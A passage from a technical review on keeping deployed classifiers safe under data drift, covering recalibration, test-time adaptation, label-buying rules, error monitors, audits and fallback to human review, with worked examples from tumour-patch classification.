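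The temperature does matter if the classifier labels only patches above a confidence cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, it would label every patch in the sample before recalibration and none afterwards. With two categories, though, the operator could get the same result by leaving the temperature at 1 and raising the cut-off to 99.1%.

Recalibration also needs labels. In the example, the operator had learned from the 100 labels that the error rate was about 20% before anyone calculated a temperature. If the labels come from a random sample of current inputs, the operator has carried out an audit and can use the same labels to recalibrate with little extra work.

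### When class frequencies change

An operator could instead fit the temperature once, on old labels, and keep using it. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested how well this works when class frequencies change. They compared seven systems, including language models and trained classifiers, on five English text datasets. They fitted the recalibration on labelled examples with the original class frequencies, then resampled the test data to change them.

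A separate experiment measured how many labels a classifier called DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options without training on the task. DeBERTa was trained on between 100 and 5,000 labels, and on the full training sets.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Labels for recalibration | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 3 | 1,921 | 100–250 |
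| FPB | Financial sentiment | 3 | 775 | 250–500 |
| TREC-6 | Type of question | 6 | 498 | 1,000–2,500 |
| HWU64 | Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 1,076 | 2,500–5,000 |
| CLINC150 | Requests to an assistant | 150 | 2,994 | Not clearly, even with 14,939 |

The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. When the class frequencies changed, this error rose more with temperature scaling than without recalibration in 31 of the 35 combinations of system and dataset. The error after the change could still be lower with temperature scaling, because it often started lower.

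A correction for class frequencies did better. It multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new class frequency q to the old one π, then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p'(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

If half the old patches were tumour but only 10% of the new ones are, the correction multiplies the tumour probability by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the normal probability by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A patch with an 80% probability of tumour then gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for tumour and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 for normal, so its corrected probability of tumour is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 31%. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the predicted class and therefore the error rate.

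The operator can estimate the new frequencies without labels. The expectation–maximisation algorithm starts from the old frequencies, corrects the probabilities for all the new inputs, and averages them to get a better estimate of the frequencies. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate settles.

The best method in the study first fitted a temperature and a separate adjustment for each class to the old labels, then ran this algorithm on the new inputs. It had the lowest calibration error in 13 of 14 cases on FPB and HateXplain, the two datasets where most systems were poorly calibrated. On HateXplain, it reduced Jev's error from 0.271 to 0.071, while the frequency correction alone reduced it to 0.254. Most of the improvement came from fixing miscalibration that existed before the frequencies changed.

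Good calibration would let an operator estimate the error rate from the classifier's average confidence. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the calibration error, so with the calibration error of 0.071 that Iqbal and colleagues found, the estimate would be off by at most about seven percentage points. But they needed labels for the test data to measure the calibration error.

The frequency correction also assumes that each class looks the same as before. A new scanner breaks this assumption, so Iqbal and colleagues call their results an optimistic case. Even in their simulations, a confidence cut-off chosen on old data could fail badly. Averaged over many changes in frequency, the error rate among answers above the cut-off rose by at most 2.3 points, but in the worst single case it rose by 35.

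### Adapting without labels

Recalibration leaves the network unchanged, while adaptation changes how it processes an image. Operators might want adaptation because image defects can make a network much less accurate. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that a standard image network's accuracy falls from 76.1% on ordinary photographs to 18% on photographs with defects such as noise and blur.

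One approach is to reduce the entropy of the classifier's answers, a measure of how uncertain they are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

An answer with probabilities of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one with 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. After each batch of inputs, the method adjusts the network slightly to lower the average entropy of its answers. As Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) explain in *WISE-ATTA*, the idea is that many changes in the data make a classifier less confident without changing its top answer. Making it more confident then helps it cope with inputs that have changed a little more.

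However, entropy also falls when an update makes the classifier more confident in a wrong answer, so an operator who tracks entropy sees what looks like steady progress whether or not the classifier's answers are getting better. The classifier can even reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every image with full confidence. Over long periods, small mistakes can build up because each update starts from the classifier the previous one produced.

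*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak et al., 2025) reports a case where adaptation eventually made a classifier much worse. The researchers tested TENT, a well-known entropy method, which they had modified to learn from a little feedback about its answers. They used CIFAR100-C, a set of small damaged photographs in 100 categories, and changed the type of damage as the test went on. TENT was right on 49.7% of images with the first type of damage, compared with 10.6% for the unchanged model. By the last type, TENT had fallen to 2.6%, while the unchanged model scored 44.6%.

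A simpler method updates normalisation statistics. Many image networks standardise their internal values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both measured during training. This method measures them on the incoming batch instead. If a new scanner adds two units to some internal value on every patch, the batch mean also rises by two, so subtracting it removes the shift.

But the batch mean also depends on what the images show. Suppose an internal value averages 6 on tumour patches and 4 on normal ones. In an evenly mixed batch the mean is 5, so subtracting it leaves tumour patches at about +1 and normal patches at about −1. In a batch of only tumour patches the mean is 6, so subtracting it leaves them at about 0 and removes the difference the network needed to recognise them. Checking the standardised values would not reveal the problem, because their mean is always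 zero.

This method can help a lot when batches are well mixed. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it raised accuracy on CIFAR10-C, a similar set with ten categories, from 57.2% to 78.4% without labels.

An operator also cannot pick the best adaptation method once and rely on it. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on 15 types of image damage under 16 kinds of time pressure, such as fixed deadlines. The method that won most often without time limits lost in 211 of the 240 tests with them. If a slow method misses half the batches, it must be twice as accurate as the unchanged model on the rest to match it overall.

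### Using labels to choose an adaptation

A few labels can show whether an adaptation helps before the operator uses the adapted model's answers. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, a program that chooses whether and how to adapt the model for each batch. Its options typically include leaving the model unchanged, updating its normalisation statistics, and averaging its answers for an image and its mirror image. PORTAL finalises every option's answers before it buys any labels, so it can use each label to score every option. It buys labels for one part of a batch and uses the chosen option on the other part.

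The researchers tested PORTAL on PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with a model trained only on photos. Combining updated statistics with mirror images worked well when the picture styles arrived one after another or mixed together. The same rule failed when the images arrived class by class, as one would expect from the all-tumour batch example.

| Rule, with images arriving class by class | Accuracy |
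|---|---|
| Always adapt | 22.58% |
| Never adapt | 50.88% |
| PORTAL | 51.28% |

PORTAL's labels avoided nearly all the damage but improved on doing nothing by only 0.4 points. They also show only which option is best. All three rules in the table have error rates far above the 20% threshold, so an operator who used PORTAL to pick the best option would still need an audit to learn that none was safe.

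On CIFAR-10-C, PORTAL reached 79.26% accuracy with about 612 labels, while a competing selector reached 79.20% with 7,065. Always using updated statistics with mirror images scored 79.65% with no labels. On data like these, labels cost money and slightly reduce accuracy, but they offer protection if the images start to arrive in a different order.

### When another label is not worth its price

PORTAL keeps an estimate of each option's accuracy on the current batch. It stops buying labels when no result that it can still afford would change the choice. It also stops when a label costs more than the accuracy it could add. To find that limit, Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the expected gain from any further labels:

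$$U = \min\left\{1-\mu_j,\ \sum_{a \ne j}\frac{\sqrt{d_a^2+s_a^2}-d_a}{2}\right\}$$

Here μ_j is the leading option's estimated accuracy, d_a is its lead over rival a, and s_a is the standard deviation of that lead. The standard deviation is paired, so it accounts for mistakes the two options share. If they are usually wrong on the same images, the lead is less uncertain than their separate accuracies.

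Suppose the leader is ahead of a single rival by 0.02, with a paired standard deviation of 0.05. Unless the leader is already almost perfect, the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02^2+0.05^2}-0.02}{2} = \frac{0.0539-0.02}{2} \approx 0.017$$

Further labels can add at most 1.7 percentage points to the expected accuracy on this batch. If more labels reduced the standard deviation to 0.01 and the lead stayed the same, the bound would fall to about 0.1 percentage points.

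The price of a label has to be in the same units. If the choice affects 64 patches and each wrong answer costs the operator $5, then 1.7 points are worth about $5.42. PORTAL would not buy a specialist's label at $6.67, the price in the earlier illustration, but it could still buy a lay label at $1.11. The calculation assumes both labels are correct, so it ignores the lay label's lower accuracy.

PORTAL's price rule links label prices to adaptation more directly than any of the other methods here, but it made little difference in the main PACS test. When the researchers removed the rule at their standard label price, PORTAL bought the same labels and made the same choices. With four options, PORTAL used 140 labels, compared with 393 for a rule that stopped once confidence in the choice was high enough, and accuracy was almost the same. PORTAL used fewer labels because it stopped when affordable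 labels could no longer change the choice.

The price rule did take effect in a test that set the price of each label at 0.05, or five points of batch accuracy. After PORTAL stopped, buying five more labels changed its choice in only 2.8% of cases and barely affected average accuracy. So the rule seems to stop at a sensible point, at least while conditions are stable.

Concept drift can cause PORTAL to stop requesting labels too soon. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues changed the correct labels without changing the options' answers. The version of PORTAL that relied on all its old labels requested no new ones and kept its old choice, and its accuracy late in the stream fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. A version that gave old labels less and less weight recovered to 67.7%. The researchers therefore recommend buying some labels at regular intervals even when the choice looks settled. MLDEMON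 similarly never stops requesting labels entirely.

### An alarm that needs no new labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed to detect failing adaptation without labels for new data. It raises an alarm when the model's average error since deployment is very likely above its original error rate plus a tolerance, usually five percentage points. The monitor uses 1,000 labelled examples from the original data.

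The monitor first chooses a level of uncertainty that separates right from wrong answers as well as possible on the labelled examples. It then counts how many new inputs exceed that level. Some uncertain answers are right, so it subtracts the share of the original examples that were uncertain but right. For an error rate, the basic calculation is

$$\text{current error rate} \ge \text{share uncertain now} - \text{share uncertain but right originally}$$

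If 40% of new answers are uncertain and 8% of the original answers were uncertain but right, the error rate on the new answers is at least 32%. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error from this figure. If the original error rate was at most 12%, the monitor raises an alarm once the result exceeds 17%.

Entropy minimisation makes a model's answers look more certain over time, so a fixed uncertainty threshold would soon become useless. After each update, the monitor runs the adapted model on the same 1,000 examples and resets the threshold. This also helps it detect a collapse. When the researchers gave TENT too high a learning rate, it began putting every image in the same category, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. A collapsed model also makes many mistakes on the 1,000 examples, so after the reset the monitor probably treats nearly all its answers as unreliable.

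In other tests, the monitor detected severe image noise within 25 steps for every adaptation method and raised no alarm when the data had not changed. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal and the alarm failed. Measuring how far each image was from the typical example of its category worked better.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, whose probability the researchers capped at 20% over the whole run. The model may be unsafe even if the monitor raises no alarm. For example, the monitor can miss concept drift, which does not always make the model less confident. The guarantee also assumes that uncertain but correct answers have not become much more common, or that the monitor misses enough errors to offset the increase. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can check this assumption only with labels for the new data.

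The monitor can also be slow, because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 900 batches and then 50%, the average error rate takes about 190 more batches to pass 17%, even without a margin for sampling error.

### Right-or-wrong feedback

A cheaper kind of label records only whether the model's answer is right. Lee and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 categories and made mistakes 12.7% of the time. They took 1.6 seconds to judge whether two images belonged to the same category, with a 0.8% error rate. At $20 an hour, a choice among 50 categories costs about 6.5 cents and a yes-or-no judgment about 0.9 cents. Checking a model's answer is a different task from comparing two images, so it might take a different amount of time.

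Lee and colleagues built BiTTA, a method that updates a model using feedback on whether its answers are right. In each batch of 64 images, BiTTA gets feedback on the three on which the model is least confident. It then makes the model more likely to repeat right answers and less likely to repeat wrong ones. For the other images, it runs the network several times with random parts switched off. If the average of these runs agrees with the full network's answer, BiTTA reinforces that answer.

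On CIFAR10-C, BiTTA reached 87.2%, compared with 57.2% for the unchanged model. Most of that gain came from the part of BiTTA that uses only unlabelled images, which reached 82.6% by itself. The feedback part reached only 58.9% by itself, and adding it to the unlabelled part raised the result by about 4.6 points. On CIFAR100-C, BiTTA reached 62.5%, compared with 60.7% for the best competing method given the same amount of feedback.

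The feedback in the main experiments came from the dataset's own labels and was always correct. The researchers also simulated wrong feedback, and BiTTA remained more accurate than an earlier method that relied more heavily on its labels. When they used GPT-4o, a language model, as a cheap source of full labels for that earlier method, the method's accuracy fell sharply because about 40% of the labels were wrong and the classifier learned from them.

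Right-or-wrong feedback also gives little guidance on how to correct a wrong answer, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out. If there are 100 categories, "wrong" leaves 99 possibilities. The tumour classifier would lose no information, because it has only two categories, tumour and normal, and "wrong" reveals the correct one. It would also benefit less from this feedback, since choosing between two categories is already a yes-or-no question. Reviewers also have to see the model's answer, so they may accept its mistakes, as the students with the knee X-rays sometimes did.

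### Labels that improve a model and labels that check it

BiTTA collects right-or-wrong judgements on only the three least confident images in each batch, so the share judged wrong is not the model's error rate. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of those images and on 10% of the other 61. Its true error rate is 11.4%, but the feedback shows 40%. An operator who treated the feedback as an audit would withdraw a classifier that was well within the 20% threshold. Weighting cannot correct the figure, because the confident images had no chance of being selected.

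Labels chosen for training are often unsuitable for estimating the error rate because of how they were selected. This is true of WISE-ATTA, a method by Huzaifa and colleagues, which selects an image to label only when the model is confident about many images in a batch. It picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a smoothed average of recent versions of the model. On ImageNet-K, a set of sketches, WISE-ATTA had an error rate of 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches, compared with 58.0% for a method that used one label per batch.

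An audit also has to keep the model's own judgements out of the evidence. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies models that predict the results of expensive experiments, for example in the search for new materials. Ma and Zhao prove that even a bad model can safely suggest what to test next, as long as every certified conclusion rests on real measurements. If a procedure counts the model's predictions as measurements, it can certify the wrong candidate with certainty, without running any experiments. An operator would make the same mistake by counting a classifier's confident answers as correct labels in an audit.

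Testing several adapted versions raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose an operator checks five versions, each with a true error rate of 20%, and accepts any that makes at most five errors on 50 labels. Each version has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the versions' errors were independent, at least one of the five would pass about 22% of the time. The operator can divide the allowed 5% chance of wrongly accepting a version among the five, or buy new labels to test the winner.

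An operator can use the same label to audit a classifier and then to train it. The classifier must first make a prediction on an input chosen at random or with a known probability. The operator then buys the label, scores the prediction, and only afterwards uses the label for training. The score counts as evidence about the version that made the prediction, because that version had not been trained on the label.

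PORTAL similarly uses its labels for two purposes. On PACS, it obtained 393 labels per stream, used about 71 of them to choose between options, and then used all 393 to train a better option for later batches. Accuracy rose to 72.6%, compared with 59.7% for the fixed adaptation rule. PORTAL chose the 71 because they helped separate the options, so the classifier's error rate on them would not be a fair audit either. It selected the rest uniformly, and an operator could have used those for an audit, with an allowance for the images PORTAL had already picked.

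Recalibration by temperature scaling is an easier case because it does not change any of the classifier's answers. Labels used to fit the temperature therefore remain valid for estimating the overall error rate. They are less suitable for testing whether the new confidence levels are right, because the operator adjusted those levels to match the labels.

Continuous adaptation makes auditing difficult because the model keeps changing. Ma and Zhao treat an audit as a licence that expires when someone retrains the model or the data drift. If a classifier adapts after every batch and the operator buys three random labels per batch, each version gets only three labels. Pooled across versions, the labels can show how well the versions did on average, but not whether the latest one is safe. An update that helps on the current batch can also hurt later. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, keeping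 an update raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch but lowered it by 0.20 points on the next.

The number of labels needed also differs between the two purposes. In experiments by Iqbal and colleagues, DeBERTa needed a few hundred labels to overtake Jev on a task with three classes and thousands on one with 64. The exact binomial check of an overall error rate needs the same number of labels for three classes as for 150. The 78 error-free labels it needs at step 1,000 would do very little to train a classifier with 150 classes.

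An operator can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the deployed classifier fixed and adapting a copy in the background. The operator uses each random label first to score the deployed version and then to train the copy. At three labels per batch, the operator has 78 labels after 26 batches. Before replacing the deployed version, the operator can compare the two with Balachandran's method, which may need no further labels if they rarely disagree. If they disagree more often, the operator needs new labels that the copy has not trained on.

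## Fallback to abstention or human review

An operator who cannot show that a classifier is safe can fall back by no longer relying on it for some or all cases. Partial and full fallback suit different problems.

### Abstaining on a case or withdrawing the classifier

A classifier that can abstain on individual inputs labels the patches it is confident about and leaves the rest to a pathologist. This works if its confidence is reliably low on the patches it would get wrong. If a new scanner has made the confidence unreliable, the operator can't tell which labels to keep. It is then safer to withdraw the classifier and have people or a simpler process decide every case until the classifier passes an audit again.

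Lamaakal and colleagues tested a system whose only safeguard was to abstain on individual inputs when the classifier's confidence was below 60%. Camelyon17 has two categories, so the classifier's confidence in the one it chooses is always at least 50%, and the system abstained only when the classifier was close to guessing. It had 14 safety violations, compared with 46 for a system that only raised alarms and none for Drift2Act.

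The safety proof for Drift2Act assumes that the classifier makes no predictions during fallback, but the paper's list of actions describes fallback as abstaining on selected inputs. If the classifier keeps answering the other inputs, the proof does not cover those answers.

### The error rate among accepted cases

When a classifier abstains, its performance needs two numbers. Let s_i be 1 if it answers input i and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ_i be 1 if its answer is or would have been wrong. The error rate among accepted cases, called the selective risk, and the coverage are

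$$R^{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$$

At the easier of the two unseen hospitals, the tumour classifier was wrong on 21.3% of patches, or 213 in 1,000. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patches, it has high confidence on 700 and gets 70 of them wrong, and has low confidence on 300 and gets 143 of them wrong. If it abstains on the 300, its selective risk (the error rate on the patches it classifies) is 10% and its coverage (the share of patches it classifies) is 70%. If it classifies only the 50 patches with the highest confidence and gets one wrong, its selective risk falls to 2%, but its coverage falls to 5%.

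An operator can set a penalty for abstaining, seek the highest coverage within a limit on selective risk, or seek the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier answers inputs whose chance of error is below a cut-off and abstains on those above it, and only the cut-off differs.

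Selective risk is the average error rate among accepted cases, so the cut-off for accepting a single case can be higher than the limit on selective risk. If a third of patches have a 5% chance of error, a third 25% and a third 45%, an operator with a 15% limit can accept the first two groups, even though half of the accepted patches have a 25% chance of error.

Lamaakal and colleagues also give a certificate for selective risk. It divides an upper bound on the share of all inputs that are accepted but misclassified by a lower bound on coverage. If coverage is 70%, the required minimum coverage is 50% and the sample contains no errors, certifying a risk of 20% at step 1 takes 648 labels. Most of these labels are unnecessary because the operator can count abstentions without them. An audit that samples only accepted patches needs 180 error-free labels with the same type of bound, or 16 with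 the exact binomial check.

### When to hand over one case

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for trading errors against abstentions. In its cost-based form, let p be the classifier's chance of error on a case, C the cost of an error and r the price of a review. Keeping the case costs pC on average. Handing it to a reviewer who is always right costs r, so the operator should hand it over when

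$$p > \frac{r}{C}$$

If an error costs 100 units and a review costs 2, the cut-off is 2%, and it rises to 20% if a review costs 20. The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 patches.

| Patches | Chance of error | Review costs 2 | Review costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 clear | 1% | Keep | Keep |
| 200 doubtful | 10% | Hand over | Keep |
| 100 hard | 40% | Hand over | Hand over |

At the lower price, specialists review 300 patches and the classifier makes about 7 errors on the rest. At the higher price, they review 100 and the classifier makes about 27 errors on the rest. Once a review costs 50, the operator should send no patches to specialists, because a calibrated classifier with two categories never has more than a 50% chance of error.

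The rule depends on knowing p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. Drift can make the estimates very wrong. If the classifier's estimated chance of error is 1% on patches where it is really 20%, an operator who pays 2 for a review will accept the classifier's labels without review, at an average cost of 20 each.

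A few new labels can improve the estimates. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, train a second model to predict whether the old classifier is right. They train it on half of a small labelled sample from the current data and keep the other half for calibration. They use its predictions to build sets of plausible labels, but an operator could also use the predictions to choose which cases to send to human reviewers. The second model can use the old classifier's confidence even when that confidence is unreliable.

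### When reviewers make mistakes

If the reviewer has a chance e of being wrong on the case, handing it over costs r + eC, and the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{r}{C} + e$$

If reviewers have a 5% chance of error, the two cut-offs rise from 2% and 20% to 7% and 25%. Patches that are hard for the classifier are often hard for reviewers too. If reviewers are half as likely as the classifier to be wrong on each patch, the cut-offs are 4% and 40%. Anything that leads reviewers to repeat the classifier's mistakes, such as seeing its answer first, raises their chance of error on the cases where they could have helped.

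The same calculation helps an operator choose between a cheap reviewer and an expert. For example, a cheap reviewer might charge 2 per case and be wrong on 10% of cases, while an expert charges 20 and is wrong on 1%. If an error costs 100, the expected cost per case is 12 with the cheap reviewer and 21 with the expert. If an error costs 1,000, the expected cost is 102 with the cheap reviewer and 30 with the expert. The expert is the better choice once an error costs more than 200.

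### Do expensive labels favour fallback?

An operator who can't afford audits might fall back more often. Lamaakal and colleagues describe this shift in Drift2Act, but they use a fixed charge for fallback, and a hospital may rely on the same pathologists for both audits and fallback.

If so, both prices rise together. At step 1,000, an exact audit needs at least 78 labels, while withdrawing the classifier for a whole window means reviewing 1,024 patches. At a price of 2 units each, the audit costs 156 units and withdrawal costs 2,048. At a price of 20, they cost 1,560 and 20,480. Withdrawal costs about 13 times as much in both cases. At two minutes per patch, the audit takes 2.6 hours of a specialist's time and withdrawal takes 34 hours.

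Contrary to the claim, Chow's rule implies that the operator should refer fewer single cases for review when the price of review is higher. If specialists are expensive, that is a reason to use them less for both audits and fallback.

Expensive labels can make fallback more attractive if fallback goes to something cheaper than a specialist, such as a default action. A spam filter could deliver every email, and a laboratory could treat every patch as suspicious and order another stain. If the default costs 1 unit per patch, including any harm it causes, a window of 1,024 patches costs 1,024 units. This is more than an audit costs at the lower label price but less than it costs at the higher price. If the default costs 8 units per patch, the audit is cheaper at both prices.

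A default also changes how individual cases are handled. With a default at 8 units per patch, the operator in the earlier table would still send the 300 doubtful and hard patches to specialists if a review costs 2 units, but would give all 300 the default if a review costs 20. The classifier would answer the same 700 patches with the same 7 errors in both cases, so its safety record would not change even though specialists would no longer read the other 300.

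Delay is another fallback. It saves money if a later test or an ordinary appointment would settle the case anyway. If a specialist eventually has to read the patch, delay only postpones the payment and adds the harm of waiting.

### Missed tumours and false alarms

Chow's rule in this simple form gives every error the same cost, but a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, derive a rule with two thresholds. If f is a calibrated classifier's probability of tumour, the operator should hand over the case when

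$$\frac{r}{C_{\text{miss}}} \le f < 1-\frac{r}{C_{\text{alarm}}}$$

If a missed tumour costs 100, a false alarm costs 70 and reviewing a patch costs 10, the classifier should send patches with a tumour probability between 10% and 86% to a human reviewer. If review costs 30, the range shrinks to 30–57%. If it costs more than about 41, the classifier should decide every patch itself.

When the classifier is not calibrated, the best thresholds are unknown, so the paper's method, H2T2, learns them as cases arrive. It gives each possible pair of thresholds a weight and lowers the weight of pairs that would have led to higher losses. The researchers tested it on five combinations of dataset and classifier, with 10,000 cases each. The "reviewer" was a larger remote model whose answers they treated as always right, so the tests don't cover human reviewers who are tired or mistaken.

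H2T2's loss was up to 55% lower than that of an earlier method with a single threshold. The 55% reduction came from synthetic data, and the reduction on a dataset of phishing websites was marginal. On the phishing dataset, when the loss from handing over a case was more than 0.3 times the loss from a missed positive, never handing over any cases led to a lower loss than using H2T2.

The most relevant test for drift used a classifier trained on chest scans to classify images of breast tissue. On its own, the classifier was right on only 45% of images, and missed cancers made up 38% of all its answers. With H2T2, missed cancers fell below 1%, while false alarms rose from 17% to 28%. The drop in missed cancers may be less impressive than it sounds, because a system that called every image cancerous would miss none. H2T2 chooses its own answer for the cases it keeps, so part of the improvement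 may come from defaulting to "cancer" when the classifier is useless.

### Queues and tired reviewers

A fixed price per review also ignores the effect on other cases waiting for the same person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of this effect to the rule. The operator hands over a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the review price plus the expected cost of lengthening the queue.

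Suppose a specialist finishes a case every two rounds on average, and each round of waiting costs 1 unit per case. If no more cases follow, a case that joins an empty queue waits one round on average, and one that joins nine others waits 19. With a review price of 2 and an error cost of 100, the cut-off for review is a 3% chance of error when the queue is empty and 21% when nine cases are waiting. Nine waiting cases therefore raise the cut-off about as much as a tenfold increase in the review price would. If more cases do follow, the cut-off should be higher still, because each case handed over also delays those behind it.

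Saketos and colleagues compared a method that considered the queue for expert review with one that did not, on 50,000 medical questions answered by a small language model. Considering the queue made no difference when experts always finished a case before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. Drift makes a long queue more likely because the classifier may become unsure about many cases at once. The paper's model does not cover this surge because it treats the classifier's accuracy and the mix of cases as constant.

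Overload can also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled, and sets lower and upper limits on their workload. Under the earlier rule, if a reviewer's error rate rises from 2% to 12% late in a shift, the cut-off at a price of 2 should rise from 4% to 14%. The hurried Camelyon16 pathologists described earlier give some idea of how much time pressure can reduce accuracy.

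*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods for dividing cases between a model and a human learn their rules in advance from old labels and records of expert decisions. These rules may misassign cases after drift or staff changes.

Slow labels also prolong fallback. When Lamaakal and colleagues raised the label delay from 0 to 100 steps, the average time to return to safe operation rose from 54 to 78 steps. They attribute the increase to later confirmation that the classifier is safe.

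### What reviewed cases reveal about the rest

Each case a specialist decides also yields a label, but like BiTTA's feedback, these labels come from inputs the classifier was unsure about, so they are not a fair audit. In the earlier table, specialists who review the 300 doubtful and hard patches find about 60 classifier errors, an error rate of 20%, compared with only 6.7% across all 1,000 patches.

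The bias can also hide a rise in errors. If a new stain raises the error rate on the 700 clear patches from 1% to 20% without lowering the classifier's confidence, the 300 reviewed patches look the same as before. The 140 errors on the clear patches reach patients without anyone labeling those patches.

H2T2 avoids this by also handing over each confident case with a small probability ε and weighting the results by 1/ε, as in the weighted audits described earlier. With ε at 5%, specialists would read about 35 of the 700 clear patches and find about 7 errors after the stain changed. Each error would count as 20, which gives the correct estimate of 140.

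A certificate needs more of these random checks. With 70% coverage, a window of 1,024 patches contains about 717 accepted ones. The exact check needs 78 labels at step 1,000, so the operator would have to send about 11% of the accepted patches for review.

Higher prices reduce this checking. Moothedath and colleagues derive the probability that minimises their bound on the extra cost of learning:

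$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{\ln K}{2\beta^2 T}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here K is the number of threshold pairs, T is the number of cases, and β is the highest review price divided by the cost of the worst error. With 136 pairs, a million cases and an error cost of 100, the formula gives 18% when a review costs 2 and 4% when it costs 20. Expensive specialists therefore see fewer of the confident cases that could contain unexpected errors.

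The method by Saketos and colleagues groups cases by confidence, calculates a cautious lower bound on the classifier's accuracy in each group, and hands over cases until that bound is high enough. It does not randomly check confident cases. Without the cautious bound, a lucky run of correct answers could lead the system to accept a whole group and stop collecting the labels that would correct its mistake.

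The price of a review strongly affects how soon this method accepts the classifier's decisions without review. For a stream of 50,000 cases, with no waiting costs and no errors found, it needs 654 reviewed cases in a group when a review costs 2 and an error costs 100, but only 60 when a review costs 20. It then accepts the group and receives no new labels from it while conditions stay the same. This makes sense if accuracy never changes, as the paper assumes, but later drift in that group could go unnoticed.

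Full withdrawal has an advantage if people take over, because they decide every case and the labels no longer over-represent the difficult ones. The operator can keep the classifier running in the background, hide its answers from the reviewers, and compare its answers with theirs. The audit needed to restore the classifier then costs almost nothing extra. If the fallback is a default action, no one labels anything, and the operator has to pay for an audit to learn whether the classifier is safe again. An operator who fell back because labels were too expensive could therefore be unable to afford the audit needed to restore the classifier.

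### Harms that a violation count misses

Lamaakal and colleagues define a safety violation only in terms of the decisions the classifier issues. The table compares four responses under a 20% threshold, using the same 1,000 patches from the hospital with a 21.3% error rate. Specialists are wrong on 2% of the patches they read, and hurried reviewers on 24%.

| Response | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong decisions | Violation? |
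|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides everything | 100% | 21.3% | 213 | Yes |
| Specialists take 300 patches | 70% | 10% | 76 | No |
| Hurried reviewers take 950 patches | 5% | 2% | 229 | No |
| 950 patches wait for a decision | 5% | 2% | 1 so far | No |

The third response has no violation, yet it produces more wrong decisions than leaving the classifier unchanged. The fourth has almost no errors because almost nobody receives an answer. A minimum coverage of 50% would rule out both, but also rule out withdrawing the classifier entirely and sending every case to careful specialists, which might be the safest option.

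Recovery time has the same weakness. Lamaakal and colleagues measure how long the risk takes to fall below the threshold after drift begins, using selective risk when the classifier can abstain. A system can therefore "recover" by abstaining on difficult cases, without the classifier becoming more accurate. The paper's results tables don't report coverage, so readers cannot tell how much abstention contributes to Drift2Act's low number of violations.

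The paper also reports accuracy for the worst-off group, which it defines over all cases, including those on which the classifier abstained. Neither the alarm-only system nor the system that only abstains changes the classifier, so they should have the same score. But the abstaining system scores three or four percentage points higher on all three main data streams. This may be due to chance, or the researchers may have left out the abstained cases.

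Average coverage can hide unequal treatment. A classifier that abstains on 10% of ordinary patches and 80% of patches from a minority slice that makes up 15% of the data still has an overall coverage of about 80%. Patients in the minority slice would wait much longer if review were slow, or would mostly get the default action if there were no reviewers. Lamaakal and colleagues warn that fallback can increase human workload and send a disproportionate share of cases from some groups to review, but they measure neither effect.

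Guarantees that hold only on average have a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets could include the right label 90% of the time overall but never for the other 10%.

To find these harms, the operator has to record coverage, waiting times and errors for each group, and check the fallback process as well as the classifier. Reviewers can be wrong, so someone more reliable has to reread a random sample of the reviewed cases. This second audit also needs expert labels, so it is hardest to afford when experts are expensive.

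## How the price of a label changes the mix of actions

The calculations so far show how a careful operator should respond when labels become more expensive. Only one published experiment, which Lamaakal and colleagues ran with Drift2Act, appears to have changed the price of a label and recorded the effect. Its results are hard to interpret without knowing in detail how Drift2Act picks an action.

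### How Drift2Act chooses

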